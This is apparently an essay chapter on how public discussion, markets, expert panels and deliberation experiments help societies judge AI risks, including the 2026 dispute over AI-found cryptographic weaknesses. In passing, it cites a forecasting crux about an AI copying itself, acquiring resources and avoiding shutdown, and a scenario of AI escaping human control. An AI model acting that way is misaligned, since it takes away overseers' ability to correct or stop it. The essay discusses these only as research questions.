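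Critics are more useful if they notice different things. In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a diverse group can even beat a group of the ablest individuals. They simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own rule for which nearby numbers to check, and moved whenever it found a higher one. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same place. Teams of ten solvers chosen at random ended up about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than teams of the ten best. The best solvers used similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

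Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Three top experts can each find 60, but they trained the same way and find the same 60. Three less skilled people with different methods each find 30, with no overlap, so together they find 90. But if the experts' searches had been independent, the experts would have found about 94 together (100 × (1 − 0.4³)), more than the diverse team.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that it follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever anyone gets stuck, somebody else can find an improvement. The pool of solvers is also so large that the "best" team consists of copies of one solver. That team sometimes gets stuck, so it must lose to a team that never does. Thompson also found an error in the theorem's statement, and she thought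 the simulation showed only that some randomness helps a search.

Defenders reply that the theorem is valid even if it is easy to prove, and that its assumptions usefully show when diversity helps. But in 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the advantage of diverse teams depended on how random the simulated problem was. Diversity can be valuable, but the theorem doesn't show that a random crowd will understand engineered diseases better than virologists do.

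The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. That is roughly true of software flaws, but people who disagree about how much safety to give up for freedom may never agree on which answer is better. Personal AI could also make a diverse group less diverse if all its members consult the same AI system.

### Eight people discuss the question

Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a transcript of a discussion that covers this question. Members of Project Save the World, a peace group, read and talked in private for several weeks. Eight of them then held a public session with a moderator, Metta Spencer.

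Brian von Herzen, a scientist, argued repeatedly that AI would be a tool for good "in the hands of the many" but could be co-opted in the hands of a few. He wanted a law requiring developers to publish their models' weights. Leon Kosals, a professor, also favoured decentralised AI, but replied that AI is so powerful that even a teenager could use it to cause global harm. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, liked the idea of giving AI to everyone but pointed out that money was also meant for everyone and ended up with very few. Rose Dyson, who studies the harms of violent video games, said von Herzen's faith in the many made her uneasy.

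In one session, the group raised the dangers of lone attackers and of concentration, and a reason why wide distribution might not last, but did not settle the question. One participant said he was siding with von Herzen and Marilyn Krieger, an animal behaviourist, shortly before Krieger said she saw problems with everybody having AI.

The conversation also shows that freedom to criticise helps correct mistakes only if someone present notices them and speaks up. Von Herzen argued that international "red lines" for AI might fail because the Biological Weapons Convention had not stopped Covid-19. This argument works only if research caused the pandemic, which nobody has established. Dyson replied that past failures were no reason to stop trying, but nobody questioned the premise. Von Herzen also suggested finding large AI training sites from space by their heat, and nobody mentioned that this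 wouldn't reveal a person running a downloaded model at home.

The participants did agree that AI poses a serious risk, and most spoke in favour of a global citizens' assembly with members chosen by lot. But they were volunteers from a peace group that had charged them to take part. Spencer, the moderator, had also proposed the assembly herself, though she said a moderator shouldn't.

### Markets, panels and staged release

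In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If the contract sells for 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Anyone who has better information can profit by trading, which moves the price towards their own estimate. A market can gather scattered knowledge this way, much as the price of tin does in Hayek's example. A shy trader also has as much influence as an eloquent one with the same money.

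Prediction markets need a clear question and a way to settle it, which was a problem even for Rees and Pinker's bet. They also work badly for distant events. At 5% interest, $1 in 24 years is worth only 31 cents today, so a contract that pays $1 then would sell for about 31 cents even if the event were certain, unless the market paid interest. If the event is the end of civilisation, nobody could collect their winnings afterwards. People may also find such markets repugnant. In 2003, the US Defense Department cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East, which Robin Hanson had helped design, a day after two senators complained that it would let people bet on terrorism.

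The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects experts' reasons as well as their estimates. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. An organiser shows them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they revise their answers over several rounds. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice as high. This agreement does not show that the experts were right. Anonymity stops a prominent expert from intimidating the others, but the organiser still chooses the experts and the questions.

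Staged release gathers evidence by giving a system to a few people before everyone gets it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Testers can discover things that argument alone would not reveal. But a company's trusted testers are unlikely to include the attackers it most fears, and a trial lasting weeks can't show how a society changes over years.

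For a measurable question that will be settled soon, a market or a Delphi panel will probably give a better estimate than a public argument. But someone still has to choose the question and decide what to do about the answer. Prokhorenko told the group that even a 2% risk to humanity was unacceptable, and a market price can't show whether he is right. These methods therefore mostly inform discussion, provided that their results are public. If a panel keeps its reasoning secret, outsiders can't point out what it overlooked.

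### Too slow, and too easy to dominate

Discussion may be too slow to prevent irreversible harm. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A debate as long as the one about gun laws would end too late to help them prepare, and someone responding to an outbreak may have to act within hours.

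But people can have the discussion in advance, provided somebody sees the danger coming. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the most common methods of encrypting internet traffic. In 2016, the American standards agency NIST invited researchers everywhere to propose replacements and to attack one another's proposals. Two Belgian researchers broke one promising candidate in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST issued its first finished "post-quantum" standards in 2024. When AI companies found weaknesses in older encryption in 2026, a replacement already existed because researchers had been arguing in public for decades.

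Another objection is that powerful speakers can dominate a discussion. AI companies have money to publicise their views, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. Anyone with enough computing power could also flood a debate with persuasive messages. Closed methods have this problem too, because whoever chooses the members of a private committee can dominate it without the public noticing. In an open debate, readers can take a speaker's interests into account if they know about them.

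Some claims are also easy to check, whoever makes them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks the company's researchers found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

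The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within a few hours whether it works. The AES result is harder to check, because even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may need to judge whether the theorem expresses the right claim. Nobody can run a program to find out whether personal AI will keep the peace, so a speaker's money and reputation are likely to matter more in that debate.

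### Facts that are dangerous to share

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2011 paper that lists many kinds of hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details, as the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was. Drawing attention to a known fact can also cause harm, because an attacker may not have realised how useful it was.

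This last danger affects ordinary discussion. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily such weapons could be made. The warnings had apparently helped interest al-Qaeda in the weapons, but they may also have led governments to prepare, so the memo doesn't prove that the people who gave them should have kept quiet.

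Mill argued that when people want to suppress a true opinion as harmful, its harmfulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs to be discussed too. His argument works well for a claim such as "open-weight models are dangerous", but less well for the genetic sequence of a virus, because people don't need to see the sequence to debate whether laboratories should publish it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thinks it is probably good for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, and to let outsiders help with safety and supervise their plans. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a two-year lead could delay six months for safety work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind.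 Bostrom also acknowledges that openness could make it less likely that a small group monopolises AI's benefits, so he doesn't conclude that secrecy is always safer.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, but that there was no immediate threat to the public and NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They urged everyone to adopt those standards quickly, but did not name the affected methods or publish their own techniques.

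Some officials apparently wanted more secrecy. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei approves of this quiet cooperation.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that cites anonymous sources, adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause AI-powered cryptography work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see important findings first. Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for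 a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that modern encryption is strong largely because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. A note above the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

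Two companies independently found weaknesses, which supports her view that others could too. Keeping an attack secret for a while can still help if people use the time to replace the weak encryption, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to new encryption after the government's announcement. Pausing research is harder to justify because it also stops friendly researchers from testing the replacements. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is choosing new ones. The best argument for a pause is that it would prevent discoveries that spies could steal.

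Secrecy also made the public discussion worse. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that the companies were not hiding breakthroughs. A week later, the companies announced that they had been keeping weaknesses confidential. The government's warning also caused confusion, and experts had to explain that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). But outsiders could see the danger without knowing the secret. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had already argued that AI might break the mathematics behind private messaging and web browsing.

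### Discussing ideas and publishing tools

A researcher can warn that encryption might fail, announce that some of it has a weakness, name the affected method, or publish a program that breaks it. Each of these disclosures gives critics more to check than the one before, but also gives attackers more to use. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weakness without naming the method, so a bank could start replacing its encryption, but an outside cryptographer couldn't check the claim.

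Sometimes people ignore a warning until they see the attack demonstrated. In 1992, a British cycling magazine described how to open a common type of bicycle lock with a ballpoint pen, and little changed. In 2004, cyclists posted videos of the trick online, and the manufacturer Kryptonite exchanged hundreds of thousands of locks. The videos also taught thieves, but owners could replace a lock within weeks, whereas no one could replace everybody's immune system if a laboratory published instructions for making a virus.

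Personal AI makes it harder to share an idea without also giving people the means to use it. In the past, someone who learned that a cipher had a weakness might still have needed years of training to exploit it. If an AI can do that work, naming the cipher could be enough. Less detail may therefore be safe to publish as AI improves, particularly where weaknesses are slow to repair.

An open-weight model is also a tool. Von Herzen treated publishing weights as a way to keep AI accountable to the public, and independent researchers do learn things from studying weights that a company might not tell them. But people don't need a model on their laptops to argue about whether Meta should release it, and if they later persuade Meta that the release was a mistake, Meta can't take the model back.

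People can also debate the rules for secrecy without knowing the secrets. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. They could argue this without knowing which encryption methods were weak.

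## What studies of group discussion show

Researchers have run experiments to test whether discussion improves people's thinking. Discussion can make beliefs more accurate, bring people closer to agreement, or show them exactly where they disagree. It can do one of these without the others. For example, a group may agree on a wrong answer, and two people may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

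### Forecasting in teams

Philip Tetlock's research group used the IARPA tournament to test whether people forecast world events better when they can talk to each other. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25.

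The table shows average Brier scores for people with no training in probability, grouped by how early or late in a question's life they made their forecasts. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to a yes-or-no question gets 0.5.

| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
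| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing other people's estimates helped these forecasters slightly, and discussion helped them more, especially near the end. Team members shared news articles, explained their forecasts and encouraged one another. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak.

The teams had also been taught to demand good evidence and criticise constructively, so a group without such lessons might gain less. The researchers scored each person separately, so the table doesn't show that a team beats the average forecast of 25 people who have never spoken to each other. Such an average is often much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

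For one question in September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The teams may still have been right to think a death unlikely, and discussion could not have revealed the stabbing in advance.

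### Copying other people's answers

A crowd's average guess is often close to the truth because some people guess too high, others guess too low, and their errors partly cancel out. If people hear each other's guesses first, they may all drift towards the same mistake. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate guesses.

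On some questions, the students saw the group's guesses, or their average, between rounds. Their answers then moved much closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident.

Suppose four experts estimate how many clinics hackers will break into next year, and the true number turns out to be 120. They first guess 60, 80, 130 and 150, which average 105. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 95, 100, 110 and 115, which also average 105. The error of the average depends on how wrong the individuals are and how much they differ:

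(error of the average)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses

When the experts compare guesses, the diversity of their guesses falls from 1,325 to 62.5, and their average squared error falls from 1,550 to 287.5. The squared error of their average guess is the difference between the two, so it stays at 225. But the smaller spread could mislead anyone who uses it to judge how uncertain the experts are. The true number, 120, was inside the range of their first guesses but is outside the range of their second ones, so a health minister who saw only the second set might not prepare for it.

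In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that seeing other people's guesses can make a group's average guess more accurate if nobody has too much influence. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. Each person saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and could revise their own guess twice. When everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People whose first guesses were more accurate changed them less, so the accurate guesses gained influence.

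In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group moved towards that person's guess. The group's error fell by 43% when this brought it closer to the truth and rose by 19% when it took it further away. Public debate about personal AI probably has more in common with these networks, since the head of Meta can reach far more people than a virologist or the receptionist at a rural clinic.

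Equal influence isn't always best, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). On many questions, most guesses are fairly low and a few are far higher. If nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000, the average is 1,090, while a group that follows one member chosen at random will probably end up near 100. When guesses are spread evenly around the middle, equal influence works better.

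Estimates of catastrophic risk often vary widely, as they did in the survey about man-made epidemics. Taking the median limits the effect of extreme answers without putting anyone in charge.

### Small, separate debates

Lorenz's students and Becker's volunteers saw each other's numbers but couldn't discuss them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in a group of five.

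The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. Having a second chance to think doesn't fully explain the improvement, because people's second guesses on questions they hadn't discussed improved the average by less than 3%. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said sharing arguments had contributed more to their decisions than following the most confident person or averaging their guesses.

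Members of each group became more alike, but the groups became more different from one another, so some of the groups' errors could still cancel out. If a whole country holds a single discussion, there are no other groups to offset its errors.

These questions had definite answers, and somebody in the group might have known a useful fact. Discussion is less likely to help when people can't tell who is right. In simulations for *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging members' answers beat discussion when members were about equally skilled. Discussion did better in the long run when some members were much better than others, because the group learned whom to follow. A group can't learn in this way who is best at forecasting how personal AI will affect peace in 2040.

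Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments with a version of the Delphi method, in which a group's accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was of this kind. "AI for everyone must be safe, because most people are good" may be such an answer, since one attacker among a billion users could cause a catastrophe. "AI in fewer hands must be safer, because fewer people can misuse it" may be another, because it ignores what those few could do to everyone else.

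### Moving closer together or further apart

People who hope discussion itself will make society more peaceful may care more about agreement than accuracy. Whether discussion brings people's views closer together seems to depend largely on who takes part.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 people from two cities in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder talked to one another, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*.

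Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans, even if everyone listens fairly. Suppose each of six people knows three arguments for a climate treaty and one against it, and no two of them know the same arguments. If they share everything, each will hear 15 new arguments for the treaty and only five against. They will probably all come to favor it more strongly, although they haven't heard most of what its opponents would say. Two online communities, one worried about lone attackers and the other about powerful companies, could drift apart in the same way.

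"America in One Room", an experiment in September 2019, had a very different result. The organisers brought 523 randomly selected voters together for a long weekend, gave them balanced briefings and had them talk in moderated, mixed groups. Before the weekend, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 policy proposals. Afterwards they were closer on 22, and on 19 the change was statistically significant, according to Stanford News (2021).

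In one of the largest shifts, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues also surveyed a comparison group that didn't attend (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). This makes it less likely that news events caused the changes.

The Colorado groups had members who mostly agreed, while "America in One Room" had mixed groups, moderators, briefings and much more time. With so many differences, the experiments can't show which one mattered most. The briefings may have been important. Many of the Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and they learned that such immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. That kind of agreement rests on better information, but whoever writes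 a briefing chooses which facts people see, and a slanted one might have produced just as much agreement.

A year later, participants had mostly gone back to their old views, although they were more likely than before to take part in civic life, according to PolicyEd (2022). They had also returned to their old friends and news sources. A citizens' assembly on AI might therefore help a government make a decision at the time without changing how the country argues about AI a year later.

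### Disagreements about AI

Experts and superforecasters debating AI have been harder to persuade than the voters in "America in One Room". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the two groups had four months to debate and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

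The superforecasters and the experts had little reason to defer to each other. The superforecasters had better records on short-range questions, the experts knew more about AI, and nobody knew which mattered more for a forecast about 2100. The two groups' later scores on short-range questions didn't show whose view to trust either.

In 2023 the institute tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. For eight weeks, 22 people discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably severe disaster, by 2100. The median estimate was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

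Participants looked for *cruxes*, which in this project meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about one point.

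The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would do humanity very severe harm, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. So they disagreed less about whether AI could do terrible harm than about how soon and how complete that harm would be. The project didn't get the groups to agree on the level of risk before 2100, but it suggests that evidence from the next few years may not settle the dispute, and that governments shouldn't plan on the experts agreeing by then.

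Opponents can also agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and escape human control within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society much more slowly. In November 2025, people from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about how soon AI might match people at nearly all mental work, but they agreed that if it did so soon, it would not be a normal technology.

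They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, that developers should be more transparent, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. This last point suggests that a person can be very worried about future AI and still want most people to benefit from today's AI. The statement isn't an experiment, though, and the discussion may only have revealed agreement that the signatories already shared.

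In 2026, two writers on an online forum published essays together on whether one person or a small group could safely control the most powerful AI. One expected terrible results. The other put the chance of good or very good results at 90% to 99%, and thought they disagreed mainly about whether power makes people worse. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so the writers had no way to test who was right.

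Zuckerberg and Amodei might do better, because some of their disagreements are easier to test. In an adversarial collaboration, Zuckerberg would have to say how many harmful examples, and how serious, would make him change his strategy. Amodei would have to say what result in a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial would make him less worried about giving people open-weight models.

### Choosing how to discuss AI

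Most of these experiments tested organised discussions, in which researchers chose the participants or set the rules. They are weaker evidence about completely open public debate, in which people choose whom to listen to and famous people have the most influence. Open debate still matters because it lets critics whom no organiser thought to invite point out mistakes. But a society that wants to do more than hope for useful criticism probably has to organise some of its discussions.

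Suppose a government wants advice on whether developers should publish the weights of their best models. To estimate how much fraud would rise in the next year if they did, it could ask people to write down their own figures and discuss them in separate small groups, then combine the groups' answers. To find a rule that most citizens would accept, it would do better to bring together people who disagree, with a moderator and briefings that both sides have checked. To decide what research to fund, it could ask the strongest opponents what evidence would change their minds.

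### AI as moderator and debater

Moderated discussion is expensive. In groups of 12, a discussion among a million people would need more than 83,000 moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether online discussion with an AI-assisted moderator could have some of the same effects as face-to-face discussion. If it could, mass deliberation would become much more realistic. The "Habermas Machine", an AI system, has helped small groups in Britain find statements their members could endorse.

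AI systems could also argue with each other while people judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters defend different answers to a question about a story, and human judges who couldn't read the story chose between the answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In a debate about whether personal AI will bring peace, there would be no such text to check claims against, so a persuasive debater could mislead people more easily.

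If one company's AI moderator summarised the arguments for every group, it would have much the same influence as the best-connected person in Becker's networks. It could improve millions of people's views at once, but its errors could also mislead them all in the same direction. Organisers could reduce this danger by giving different groups moderators from different developers and comparing the groups' conclusions.
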